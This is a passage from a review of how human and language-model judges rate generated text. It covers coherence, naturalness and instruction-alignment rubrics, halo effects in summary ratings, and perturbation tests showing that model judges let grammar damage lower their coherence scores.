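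Ratings of naturalness and coherence can still diverge when both depend on several turns. Khandelwal and colleagues had a model rate 200 conversations from each of two earlier datasets as well as their own. One earlier dataset scored higher than the other for naturalness (3.95 against 3.38) but lower for coherence (2.94 against 3.42). They link its low coherence to conversations that loop.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues' naturalness scale covers both language and logic. A speaker that constantly repeats itself or is hard to understand scores 1, and one with a limited vocabulary scores 2. At 4, the speaker rarely shows any "logical inconsistency", and at 5 the judge can't tell whether it is a person or a machine. The same rubric defines coherence as logical consistency, so a speaker that contradicts itself can lose points for both naturalness and coherence.

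The scores are consistent with that overlap. GPT-4o's ratings put six user simulators in almost the same order for naturalness as for coherence. Only two of the 15 pairs were reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.73. Ratings from a second model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, also reversed two pairs, though not the same ones. Some simulators may have been better in both respects, but the shared wording would make the rankings more similar even if they were not.

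High naturalness scores also depend heavily on what the judge can compare a conversation with. GPT-4o gave one simulator an average of 4.42, close to the score for a speaker who could pass as human. But a human annotator who compared 50 of that simulator's conversations with the original conversations for the same tasks found the original more natural 42 times. For another simulator, with a slightly higher average of 4.65, the annotator found the original more natural in 31 of 50 comparisons. The annotator applied a harder test than GPT-4o because they could see the original alongside each generated conversation. Personal taste may also have affected the results, since there was only one annotator.

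Word choice is usually a surface criterion. "Your kettle has gone forth to its new habitation" is odd even when read alone. But "Your booking is confirmed" is normal English, and is wrong only because the customer ordered a kettle, which a judge would learn from the earlier turns. A rubric would probably list both faults under word choice, but a judge who scores isolated messages would catch only the first.

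### Local and global coherence

Coherence in dialogue can be local or global. Chalamalasetti and colleagues ask whether each utterance makes sense given the previous turns (local) and whether the utterances move step by step towards the user's goal (global).

A conversation can be locally coherent but globally incoherent. Suppose Marta tells a support agent that she needs to change her delivery address. The agent asks which order she means, and she says the kettle. The agent asks whether she likes it, she replies that it hasn't arrived, and the agent explains how long deliveries take. Marta thanks the agent and leaves. Each message follows from the one before, but nobody has changed the address.

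In another version, the agent asks for the new address and Marta gives it. She asks whether the kettle will still come on Friday, and the agent answers, "We also have it in red." The agent then confirms the new address and the delivery date, so Marta gets what she came for even though one reply made no sense in context.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues award 3 points if a conversation meets both conditions, 2 if it meets one and 1 if it meets neither. Both of Marta's conversations would therefore get a 2, although the first agent needs to keep track of the task and the second needs to answer the question. To choose a score, the judge has to work out which condition failed, but the score doesn't show which one it was.

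Other rubrics cover less of this. Chen and colleagues deduct a point only if a reply doesn't match what the user wanted. An agent who changed Marta's address correctly and then wrote "Done, Peter" would keep all 4 points, because the agent did what she asked. Their definition includes a logical flow of conversation, but their scoring steps never count a contradiction as a fault in itself.

Scoring each turn, as Liscio and colleagues do, works better for local coherence than for global coherence. Their judge reads the conversation so far and can tell whether the latest reply fits. But in the conversation where Marta's address never changes, no single reply is clearly at fault, so every turn could get a high score.

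Global coherence is close to task completion because the judge compares the conversation with the user's goal in both cases, but the scores can differ when the goal can't be met. If Marta asks a shop to change the delivery address for her kettle after it has left the depot, the agent might check the order, explain the problem and tell her how to contact the courier. These steps are sensible and lead towards what she wants, but the shop hasn't changed the address. A judge could reasonably give this conversation full marks for coherence and a "no" for task completion.

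### Does instruction alignment belong beside coherence?

The simplest way to measure instruction alignment is to have a judge rate it. The nearest criterion in *ToolWeave* is helpfulness, which the appendix describes as how far the dialogue addresses the user's goal. But the judge sees only the transcript and has to infer the goal from what the user says. If the scenario called for a change of address but the simulated user asked about a refund, an assistant that handled the refund well could still score 5 out of 5.

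A checklist makes the comparison with the scenario explicit. Chalamalasetti and colleagues give the judge the user's goal and have it check each intention in turn. The judge answers yes only if the conversation fulfils all of them, so a customer who wanted a train and a hotel but got only the train counts the same as one who got neither. Reporting the share of items fulfilled would distinguish the two cases.

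Chung and Freienthal instead have a model recover the scenario from the finished text. Because this judge isn't given the right answer, it can't read the scenario into a vague conversation, as a judge with a checklist might. But the method needs a fixed set of options for each setting, and it can't detect additions that the scenario ruled out.

For some tasks, researchers can check the outcome without a judge. Chalamalasetti and colleagues also compared the bookings their assistants made with the correct bookings in the dataset. Good writing can't affect the result of this comparison, but the method works only when a conversation leaves a record. A booking database can't show whether the customer sounded annoyed, if the scenario called for that.

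These checks exposed failures that a judge could miss in a coherent conversation. Some simulated customers left after finishing one of their two tasks. Some assistants guessed details they should have asked for, such as the area for a hotel, and guessed wrong. In either case, a judge who didn't know the customer's goal might see a short, polite and successful exchange.

A dialogue can also fail on instruction alignment or coherence without failing on the other, as the scrambled chat and the refund chat showed earlier, because only alignment depends on the prompt. The scrambled chat would probably score about the same as the original on a test based on recovering the scenario, since a judge could still work out that a customer wanted to change a delivery address.

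The usual reason for grouping them is that a judge can't score either from single sentences, but this is only partly true of instruction alignment. If the scenario tells the agent to write formally or keep every message under twelve words, a judge who has the instruction can check each message on its own. Whether a judge needs one sentence or the whole conversation depends on the instruction. Instruction alignment therefore fits better in a separate group of criteria that depend on the input.

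The best argument for treating coherence and instruction-following as one criterion is that speakers in a dialogue give each other instructions. When Marta asks to change her delivery address and the agent offers her a refund, the agent both ignores her request and replies incoherently. Chen and colleagues define coherence largely in terms of such failures. But this overlap covers only what the speakers ask of each other, not what the scenario asks of them. When a simulated customer departs from the scenario, the agent can still reply coherently, and the developer needs to fix the simulated customer.

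## Can people rate one criterion without being swayed by the others?

Clear definitions help only if judges can apply them one at a time. Suppose Marta's chat about the kettle is well organised but full of sentences like "I gived you my old adress". An irritated judge might give it 2 out of 5 for both grammar and coherence, without noticing that the bad grammar had lowered the coherence score. This is called the halo effect, and psychologists studied it long before anyone evaluated generated text.

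### What halo predicts

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920 in ratings of people. *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets, and the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Intelligence may help a person lead, but it's hard to see why the cleverer cadets would also have much better physiques.

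The usual explanation for halo, which Cooper discussed in 1981, is that a judge's overall impression influences every score. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found that this impression affected ratings of all the qualities about equally, however closely related the qualities really were. If people rate text in the same way, halo should raise the correlation between grammar and coherence about as much as it raises the correlation between coherence and focus.

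Judges' beliefs about which qualities go together can also affect their scores. In *Correlational Bias in Observer Ratings*, 50 people rated fictitious characters whose traits were positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated. The raters' assumptions about which traits occur together still shifted the correlations in their ratings. A judge who believes that disorganised texts are usually unfocused might likewise lower both the organisation and focus scores after noticing only one of the faults, and leave the grammar score alone. The results would look like a split between surface-level and discourse-level criteria, even though part of the split came from the judge's belief.

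Scores on different criteria also rise and fall together when the qualities themselves do, which psychologists call true halo. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in true halo, but the differences had to be extreme before they reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. The review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* proposes a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research, partly because they mix true halo with halo error, the part the judge adds. Both papers concern ratings of people, and text may be easier to score because a judge can reread it. Still, a high correlation between two criteria is weak evidence of halo error. The pattern across many criteria is more useful, since a general impression should raise all the correlations, not just some.

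### The DUC 2006 ratings

Pitler and colleagues looked at that pattern in the five language scores from the 2006 summarisation contest. They averaged each of the 35 systems' scores over the 50 questions, then calculated Spearman correlations between the averages.

| | Non-redundancy | Referential clarity | Focus | Structure and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
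| Non-redundancy | | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Referential clarity | | | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Focus | | | | 0.80 |

Scores for referential clarity, focus and structure correlate strongly with one another, at 0.76 to 0.89, but only at 0.24 to 0.54 with grammaticality. This fits the split between surface and discourse, since a judge usually needs to read several sentences to score any of the three. The same fault can also lower more than one of these scores. For example, a misplaced "But he" can lower a summary's scores for referential clarity and structure even though its grammar is fine.

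The low correlations for grammaticality don't come from a lack of variation, because the systems' average grammaticality scores ranged from 1.38 to 4.62. But the correlations are imprecise. With 35 systems, an observed correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.74.

Pitler and colleagues comment that people are unlikely to be able to focus on one criterion and ignore the rest. Even if that is true, a strong general impression should have raised the correlations for grammaticality too. It should also have linked the language scores to the score for relevant information, but that score correlated at only 0.02 with grammaticality and 0.09 with structure. Some of this effect could still be hidden if the more informative systems really did write worse.

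The average scores can't prove that the assessors judged grammaticality separately from the discourse-level criteria, because the scores partly reflect the systems' design. In Dang's results, the baseline that copied the opening of an article came first on all three discourse-level criteria but 11th for grammaticality. Copying consecutive sentences preserves their references, focus and order, so those three scores would rise together even with perfect judges. One research system, from the University of Salerno, came second or third on the discourse-level criteria but near the bottom for grammaticality. Another came 10th for grammaticality and last or second to last on the discourse-level criteria.

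System averages can also correlate when the scores for individual texts do not. Suppose system A writes one summary that gets 5 for focus and 3 for structure, and another that gets 3 and 5. System B's two summaries get 3 and 1, then 1 and 3. System A averages 4 on both criteria and system B averages 2 on both, so the averages correlate perfectly, but the correlation between focus and structure across the four summaries is zero.

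The contest also provides some evidence about what goes into an overall impression. The assessors gave their overall scores without access to their other scores. Dang used a linear regression for each of the ten assessors to estimate how much the overall score changed with each of the other scores when the rest stayed the same. On average, the overall score rose by about 0.53 for each one-point rise in the score for relevant information, 0.23 for structure and coherence, and 0.04 for grammaticality.

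The assessors differed a lot. One gave structure a weight of 0.53 and information only 0.20, while another gave information 0.73 and structure a slightly negative weight. The weights for structure, focus and referential clarity are also hard to separate because those scores rise and fall together. Good writing could still make up for missing information, as in one summary about global warming that got 3 for information and 5 overall. If an overall impression does affect other scores, these results suggest that it reflects information and structure more than grammar.

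### Correlations between scores for single summaries

*A Data Set for the Analysis of Text Quality Dimensions in Summarization* (Mieskes, Loza Mencía and Kronsbein, 2020) avoids the problem with averages by correlating the scores a person gave to individual summaries. Its 26 trained annotators each read one summary on each of 49 topics and scored it from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

| | Spelling | Referential clarity | Focus | Structure | Readability | Overall quality |
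|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Coherence | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The split also appears in scores for single texts, where grammaticality and coherence correlated at 0.22. It is less sharp than in DUC 2006, where referential clarity correlated with structure at 0.76, compared with 0.37 for single texts. Some of that drop is expected, because the DUC 2006 scores were averaged over 50 questions, which removes much of the noise in individual scores.

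The highest figure for coherence, 0.71 with structure, partly reflects the wording of the rubric, which defined structure as a flow of information that is easy to follow and coherence as a logical flow with understandable connections. With definitions this similar, an annotator would have had trouble justifying very different scores for the two on the same summary.

The readability scores are more surprising. Mieskes and colleagues defined readability as whether the text is easy to read "in terms of chosen words", which a judge can mostly assess from single sentences. But the annotators' readability scores followed coherence (0.58) more closely than grammaticality (0.43). Despite the definition, they may have given disorganised summaries low scores because they found them hard to read. That would be reasonable given the everyday meaning of "readable", but a researcher who relied on the written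 definition would take the scores as evidence about vocabulary.

Mieskes and colleagues also paid online crowd workers to compare pairs of summaries on six of the criteria. The crowd workers seemed to separate the criteria less than the trained annotators did. Non-redundancy and structure correlated at 0.43 in their choices, compared with 0.13 in the trained annotators' scores. However, the crowd workers compared a partly different set of systems. Their correlations also used the combined votes of seven people, which are less noisy than one person's scores and so tend to correlate more strongly.

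### Experts and crowd workers on the same summaries

A fairer comparison would give both groups the same texts and rubric. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, did this with 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Coherence: the collective quality of the sentences, using DUC's question about structure and coherence.
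- Consistency: whether the source article supports every fact in the summary.
- Fluency: the quality of individual sentences, using most of DUC's grammaticality question.
- Relevance: whether the summary includes the important content and nothing superfluous.

The experts had all written about summarisation, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowd workers had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks. Everyone saw the article beside a group of summaries that included a reference summary for comparison.

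Fabbri and colleagues report the average scores for three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. The first summary is sound. The second mentions a tourist and then continues "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to have fallen. It also says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The third says it was "caught on camera camera camera".

| Summary | Judges | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
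|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Sound | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Wrong person and facts | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Wrong person and facts | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Repeated words | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Repeated words | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts gave the second summary high marks for its sentences and low marks for its facts, and did the reverse for the third. The crowd's scores all fell between 2.8 and 4.0. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the contrast, so the examples don't show how common it is.

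Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, measured the contrast over all 1,600 summaries. They took the median score from each group and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between criteria, treating the coherence and relevance scores, for example, as if they came from two judges. A high alpha means the two criteria received similar scores.

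The crowd's scores had an alpha between 0.36 and 0.57 for every pair of criteria. The experts' scores for coherence agreed with those for relevance (0.52), and their scores for consistency agreed with those for fluency (0.43), but the other four pairs had alphas between −0.20 and −0.15. Unlike the experts' scores, the crowd's follow roughly the pattern we would expect if raters scored every criterion from a general impression of the text.

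The negative values are easy to overinterpret, because alpha falls when two sets of scores have different levels, even if they rise and fall together. Suppose three summaries get 1, 2 and 3 for coherence and 3, 4 and 5 for fluency. The correlation is perfect, but alpha, calculated from squared differences, is 0. With a larger gap it would be negative. SummEval has such a gap. The median expert score for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and coherence scores were much lower.

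Fabbri and colleagues list the experts' average scores for 17 systems and variants. The Spearman correlation between coherence and fluency across these averages is about 0.64, so systems with better sentences tended to have better organised summaries too. The alpha between the two criteria is −0.17, but it is based on single summaries rather than system averages, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the negative alpha clearly doesn't mean that fluent systems were incoherent.

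The difference in level also helps explain why the experts' two groups don't match the surface/discourse split. Judges can rate fluency from single sentences but need the source article to rate consistency, yet the two criteria fall in the same group. Most systems scored close to 5 on both, which is enough to produce some agreement. The scores for one system are better evidence that the experts could separate surface from discourse, because it averaged 4.50 for fluency and only 2.38 for coherence.

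### What did the experts have that the crowd lacked?

Both groups had the same written instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference. Expertise may explain part of it. People who have studied summaries have probably seen many with good sentences in a bad order and know to look for them.

But the experts also had a second round of scoring, in which they reviewed cases where their scores differed by more than two points and could see each other's scores. Their agreement rose from an alpha of 0.41 before this review, slightly below the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71 after it. Reviewing disputed cases may have taught them where one criterion ends and another begins, and crowd workers might have learned the same thing from a second round. The review also makes later comparisons between the two groups less informative. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports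 much higher agreement on relevance among SummEval's experts than among its crowd workers, but doesn't separate the effect of expertise from that of the second round.

Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the crowd's overall view of a summary biased its scores on all four criteria. If so, that view differed greatly from the experts', because the correlation between the two groups' scores was close to zero. Some workers may have read carelessly and given similar numbers each time. Haldar and colleagues found that the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, whereas the experts' varied by criterion. Careless scoring and halo can both make criteria look alike, but a careless worker needs replacing or better pay, while a careful worker prone to halo may need training or a task that covers one criterion at a time.

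Other researchers have had trouble with the same four criteria. In *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a multilingual study of summarisation metrics, the researchers originally considered having crowd workers rate all four. They report that agreement in earlier experiments was close to zero and that annotators seemed to struggle with the subtle differences. They kept only coherence and consistency. Low agreement alone wouldn't show that people confused the criteria, since agreement also falls when the texts are similar.

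The evidence so far is about summaries, and judges have more to keep track of in a conversation. The Estonian annotators called most of the support dialogues coherent even though they complained about the wording, so awkward language evidently did not stop them from recognising a conversation that made sense. But they could only answer yes or no for coherence, so a small halo effect that would have lowered a dialogue's score by one point on a five-point scale might not have changed their answer.

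### When the instructions join the criteria

Judges can also give similar scores because the rubric combines the criteria, as many of the earlier definitions do. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who build or evaluate text generators and surveyed another 61. Of the survey respondents, 47% counted coherence among their most important criteria, 44% counted fluency, and 21% counted readability.

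One interviewee had learned from linguists that fluency and grammaticality are clearly distinct, but thought most people in language technology didn't know the difference. Another found that the terms overlapped, particularly when people evaluate text by hand. These are two people's views, paraphrased by Zhou and colleagues, but they match the definitions in published work. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), for instance, defines fluency as correct grammar, word choice and spelling.

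Zhou and colleagues point out that the confusion can harm speakers of some varieties of English. If a rubric treats the rules of mainstream US English as the only grammar, a judge following it will mark down sentences that are correct in African American Language or Appalachian English. If the rubric also equates fluency with grammaticality, the same sentences will lose points for fluency, even though native speakers would find them natural.

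Recent instructions to human judges still combine criteria, and do so in different ways:

- *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) defines fluency as grammatical English and tells judges to treat any grammatical sentence as natural. "I performed the order of a kettle on the previous day" would get full marks.
- *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) gives native speakers a five-point fluency scale on which a text can score 3 for either grammatical errors or awkward constructions.
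- *C³TG* (2025) includes "contextual coherence" in its definition of fluency, along with sentence structure and vocabulary.

Under the last definition, a judge must give a chat a lower fluency score if its turns are out of order, so a correlation between fluency and coherence scores under that rubric would not be evidence of a halo effect.

Some researchers instead try to keep the scores separate. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs judges to score relevance and fluency "separately and independently". Judges may not be able to follow this instruction if they don't notice one score influencing the other.

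*Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) uses task order as well as wording to keep fluency and adequacy separate. Judges first scored a text's fluency without seeing the reference text, and only then scored how much of the reference's meaning it included. They therefore couldn't lower the fluency score for a missing fact they didn't yet know about. The adequacy form also included a reminder that adequacy was "not a question of fluency", which matters because judges had already seen the writing.

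The same method would keep a conversation's lack of coherence from affecting its grammar score, since a judge could score the sentences in random order before reading the whole. Bad grammar could still affect the coherence score, because a judge has to read Marta's sentences, including the one with "gived" in it, to decide whether her conversation makes sense.

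## Do language-model judges mark down coherence when only the grammar is damaged?

When people's scores for two criteria rise and fall together, it is hard to tell whether the judges mixed up the criteria or the texts really were good or bad on both. Researchers can remove much of that doubt by deliberately damaging the texts. If two versions of Marta's chat differ only in their spelling, and a judge scores the misspelled one lower for coherence, the spelling must have caused the drop.

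### How a perturbation test works

Researchers call this a perturbation test. It has four steps:

1. Take a text that is good on every criterion, and have the judge score it on each one.
2. Damage it in one known respect, for example by changing "gave" to "gived".
3. Have the judge score the damaged version with the same rubric.
4. For each criterion, subtract the new score from the old one, then average the differences over many texts.

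A judge passes the directional test if the scores that should fall do fall, and passes the invariance test if the other scores stay the same. Suppose the original chat gets 5 for both grammaticality and coherence, and the misspelled version gets 2 for grammaticality and 4 for coherence. The judge passes the directional test because grammaticality fell by 3, but fails the invariance test because coherence fell by 1.

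Neither an invariance test nor a directional test means much alone, because a judge that gives every text a 5 passes every invariance test and one that takes two points off after any change passes every directional test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran both tests on seven model judges that had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At a setting where the judges kept their verdicts after about 94% of harmless edits, they changed them after only 32% of the edits that pushed a claim too far.

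*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier version of this method to test 25 automatic metrics for evaluating text, most of them formulas or small trained models. Its 34 templates covered 18 criteria and damaged text in ways such as dropping words, reordering sentences or having a chatbot contradict itself. The researchers also tested harmless changes, such as replacing "we are" with "we're", which should not affect scores. Fifteen annotators rated the seriousness of each kind of damage from 0 to 10, which gave the researchers an estimate of how far each score should drop.

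Most of those metrics gave a text one overall score, so the test could show that a metric missed a fault, but not that a grammar fault had lowered a coherence score. Researchers can check for this with model judges because they can define any criterion in the prompt.

### Three judges, 18 kinds of damage

Hu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind. They had already seen signs that GPT-3.5's scores for the SummEval summaries did not keep the four criteria separate. Its score for one criterion sometimes followed the experts' scores for a different criterion more closely than their scores for the same one, and its four scores mostly resembled one another more than the experts' did. GPT-3.5's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.41 for fluency, 0.58 for coherence, 0.50 for relevance and 0.57 for consistency. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts on fluency (0.62), relevance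 (0.59) and consistency (0.75), and about equally well on coherence (0.57), but its scores seemed to overlap even more than GPT-3.5's.

For the main experiment, the researchers collected 1,000 texts: 200 news summaries, 200 chat summaries, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. People had written the chat summaries, and GPT-4 wrote or improved the rest because the reference texts in the original datasets were often poor. The researchers then made 18 damaged versions of each text. They used simple rules for four kinds of damage, such as misspelling words or reordering sentences. GPT-4 produced the other 14 from handwritten examples, and the researchers inspected a sample.

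The judges were the late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Prometheus, an open model with 13 billion parameters trained on 100,000 evaluations written by GPT-4. Each judge saw the source material, the text and the definition of one criterion, wrote a short analysis and gave a score from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged ten scores for each text. The 11 criteria were those of the tree described earlier, in which grammaticality comes under fluency and fluency under readability. Damaged grammar should therefore lower the scores for all three, but not the score for coherence.

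Judges scored each criterion in a separate prompt that didn't include their scores for the others, so any overlap can't come from scoring several criteria together.

### What GPT-3.5 marked down

The original texts scored around 5 on every criterion, so the largest possible drop was about 4 points. The table shows the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores, using the most detailed definitions, for seven of the 18 kinds of damage.

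| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Readability | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 3.06 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 3.36 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.88 |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.97 | 2.43 | 2.28 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Wrong connectives | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
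| Unsupported details added | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| Fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.09 |

GPT-3.5 marked down coherence even when only the grammar was damaged. Spelling mistakes lowered a text's coherence score by an average of 1.16 points, nearly eight times as much as putting its sentences in the wrong order. That average could mean that nearly every text lost about a point, or that three in ten lost all their points and the rest lost none.

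The confusion was only partial, though. Spelling mistakes and wrong verbs lowered grammaticality scores about three times as much as coherence scores. GPT-3.5 also mostly separated made-up details from the quality of the writing. Adding unsupported information to a summary lowered its non-hallucination score by 2.17 but its coherence score by only 0.22.

Conflicting facts had a much broader effect. In one example, the original summary said that Josh didn't know which tablet to buy and that his friend Brian thought other brands were better than Apple. In the damaged version, Josh roughly knew what he wanted and Brian thought Apple was the best. The English was still perfect, and the judge was supposed to ignore "content and meaning" when scoring grammaticality. Yet conflicts of this kind lowered the grammaticality score by an average of 2.78 points, almost as much as wrong verb forms did.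 All 11 scores fell by at least 2.5 points, which is what we would expect if a bad general impression had lowered them all.

The prompt may have made this worse by including the source material even when the judge was scoring grammar, which let the judge see the conflict. A judge who saw only the summary could not have known what Brian really thought. The 2.78 therefore applies to judges who see the source, and a dialogue rubric that shows the scenario alongside the chat might run the same risk.

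### GPT-4 found more faults but spread the penalty

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the directional test but worse on the invariance test, where damaged grammar and conflicting facts lowered many scores that should have stayed the same. Hu and colleagues found this surprising, but the two results may have the same cause. A judge has to detect a fault before it can lower the wrong score because of it. If GPT-4 detected more of the damage and lowered most of its scores in response, it would do better on the directional test and worse on the invariance test.

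GPT-4's scores for overall quality fit that explanation. When the researchers negated part of a text, the score from GPT-4 fell by 1.93 and the score from GPT-3.5 by 0.31. Spelling mistakes lowered the scores by 2.64 and 1.70, respectively. Reordering sentences lowered them by only 0.21 and 0.12, so GPT-4 was hardly more sensitive to order than GPT-3.5. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested GPT-4 on only a fifth of the data, as it was expensive to run.

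Although it was trained specifically as a judge, Prometheus did worst on both tests and barely distinguished the criteria. The researchers suggest that its small size and its GPT-4 training data may be responsible.

### Was reordering the sentences real damage?

The reordered texts may not have been much worse than the originals, in which case a drop of only 0.15 for coherence isn't a serious failure. The news summaries had only three or four sentences. The reordered summary about Josh opens with his plan to call Brian after work "to talk about it", moves on to Brian's advice about brands, and only then explains that Josh is looking for a tablet and can't decide between brands. The "it" now comes before the thing it refers to. The summary is worse, but a reader can still follow it, and a careful human judge might take off one point or none.

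Other work on shuffling supports this doubt. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) compared how predictable texts were to GPT-2, an early language model, in their original and shuffled orders. With all the sentences shuffled, the original was more predictable in 86% of stories and 96% of dialogues. The researchers then shuffled only the earlier sentences and measured how predictable the last one was. It was more predictable after the original order in 50% of stories, which is no better than chance, and 72% of dialogues. Reading through the results, they found that in some cases the last sentence also made sense after the sentence that now preceded it.

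Longer texts give a judge more evidence to judge by. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) reports that a trained model distinguished original newspaper articles from shuffled ones with 97.8% accuracy. But choosing between two versions is easier than scoring one, and a model trained on shuffled articles may learn to detect shuffling without learning much about coherence in general.

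So the small size of the coherence drop proves little. The other criteria are more informative, because reordering lowered grammaticality and fluency by 0.17 each, slightly more than it lowered coherence. Even if the damage was mild, a judge who recognised it as a problem of coherence should have lowered that score the most. Coherence also fell less than grammaticality when the summary had wrong connectives. In that version, Josh doesn't know which brand to choose, and "therefore, according to Brian, other brands are better than Apple". Coherence fell by only 0.05, even though its definition specifically mentioned "reasonable conjunctions".

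These results also don't show whether GPT-3.5 would lower its grammar score for a serious coherence fault, because the coherence damage hardly changed its scores. Testing this would require damage that the judge clearly detects, such as a customer giving an address after the agent has already confirmed it.

### Could bad spelling really harm coherence?

A judge may be right to lower the coherence score somewhat when only the grammar is damaged. With enough spelling mistakes, a reader can't understand the sentences well enough to see how they fit together.

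The damage in the published example is light. Five of its 41 words are misspelled, including "wantts", "kno" and "cheapr", but the links between its sentences are as clear as before. Swapping neighbouring words does more harm, as in "Josh wants to buy a and tablet doesn't know which brand he should choose", where the reader has to work out where one clause ends and the next begins. Swapped words lowered GPT-3.5's grammaticality scores less than misspellings did (by 3.36 against 3.65) but lowered its coherence scores more (by 1.74 against 1.16). Part of the drop in coherence may therefore be a reasonable response to text that is harder to follow.

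That can't be the whole explanation, because scores that have nothing to do with following the text also fell. Spelling mistakes lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22, slightly more than the coherence score, even though "cheapr" doesn't contradict anything in the source. They also lowered the non-hallucination score by 0.48. At least some of the drop in coherence probably came from judges penalizing the spelling itself, though the experiment can't show how much.

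Far worse spelling can have little effect on newer models' scores when spelling is irrelevant to what they are scoring. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested their company's scoring system, which uses GPT-5 models to assess students' answers for skills such as collaboration. They inserted, deleted or replaced characters at random in 545 answers. The average score was 3.11 out of 5 for the originals, 3.06 with 5% of characters altered and 2.98 with 30% altered, even though people could barely read the text by then. It fell to 1.70 at 50%. By comparison, the misspelled summary about Josh has errors in about 2% of its characters.

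This shows that bad spelling doesn't always lower a model judge's other scores, but not that GPT-5 models would ignore it when scoring coherence, which is much closer to grammar than collaboration is. The system's models also look for particular features in an answer, which a statistical formula fitted to human ratings then converts into a score. This extra step may reduce the effect of bad spelling.

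### What the human check established

To confirm which scores each kind of damage should lower, Hu and colleagues recruited 40 annotators with certificates in English. The annotators compared an original and a damaged text side by side on one criterion, whose definition they were given. They could choose either text as better, call the two equal, or say they were uncertain. With the detailed definitions, the most common answer matched the researchers' expectations for 187 of the 198 combinations of damage and criterion (94.4%). The annotators agreed, for instance, that spelling mistakes leave coherence intact and that reordering sentences harms it.

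The check covered only four of the 1,000 original texts, one from each dataset. That gave 72 pairs, which the annotators judged repeatedly, using 80 different wordings of the criteria. An unusually clear or confusing text among the four could have changed several of the answers.

The annotators also had an easier job than the models, which scored each text by itself. The annotators saw both versions, so they could tell that only the spelling had changed and that coherence must be equal. Given only the misspelled summary, some of them might have taken a point off for coherence too, as the SummEval crowd workers seem to have done. The human check therefore supports the answer key, but it doesn't show that the models confuse the criteria more than people do.

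It also doesn't measure the size of a drop. An annotator who answered "worse" for a reordered summary might have meant a tenth of a point or two points. Severity ratings like those Sai and colleagues collected would have helped to show whether 0.15 was too small.

The annotators disagreed with the key in a few cases. They apparently thought that spelling mistakes didn't affect readability, although its definition mentioned grammar errors. They also overlooked repetition when scoring fluency, although the definition included it. GPT-3.5 did the same, lowering fluency by only 0.20 for repetition. When the researchers sorted the results into scores that should fall and scores that should stay the same, they left out any combination of flaw and criterion on which the annotators and the key disagreed.

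### Better definitions and instructions made little difference

To test whether vague definitions caused the confusion, the researchers tried five levels of detail, from the bare name of a criterion to a description of every point on the scale. With more detail, GPT-3.5 lowered its scores somewhat more for the damage it was supposed to penalise, and its scores on different criteria became a little less alike. But the drops on criteria that the damage shouldn't have affected changed erratically as the definitions became more detailed.

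When the researchers removed the criterion from the prompt, the judges still reacted to bad grammar and conflicting facts. This suggests that models penalise these faults by default, whichever criterion they are given.

A later experiment on a different task also found that the wording of a criterion often has little effect on a judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 health conversations unchanged but reversed the meaning of the criterion, so the verdicts should have reversed too. Only 16.8% did for replies written by Google's Gemma, and 32.2% for replies written by Meta's LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand.

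Hu and colleagues also tried several remedies:

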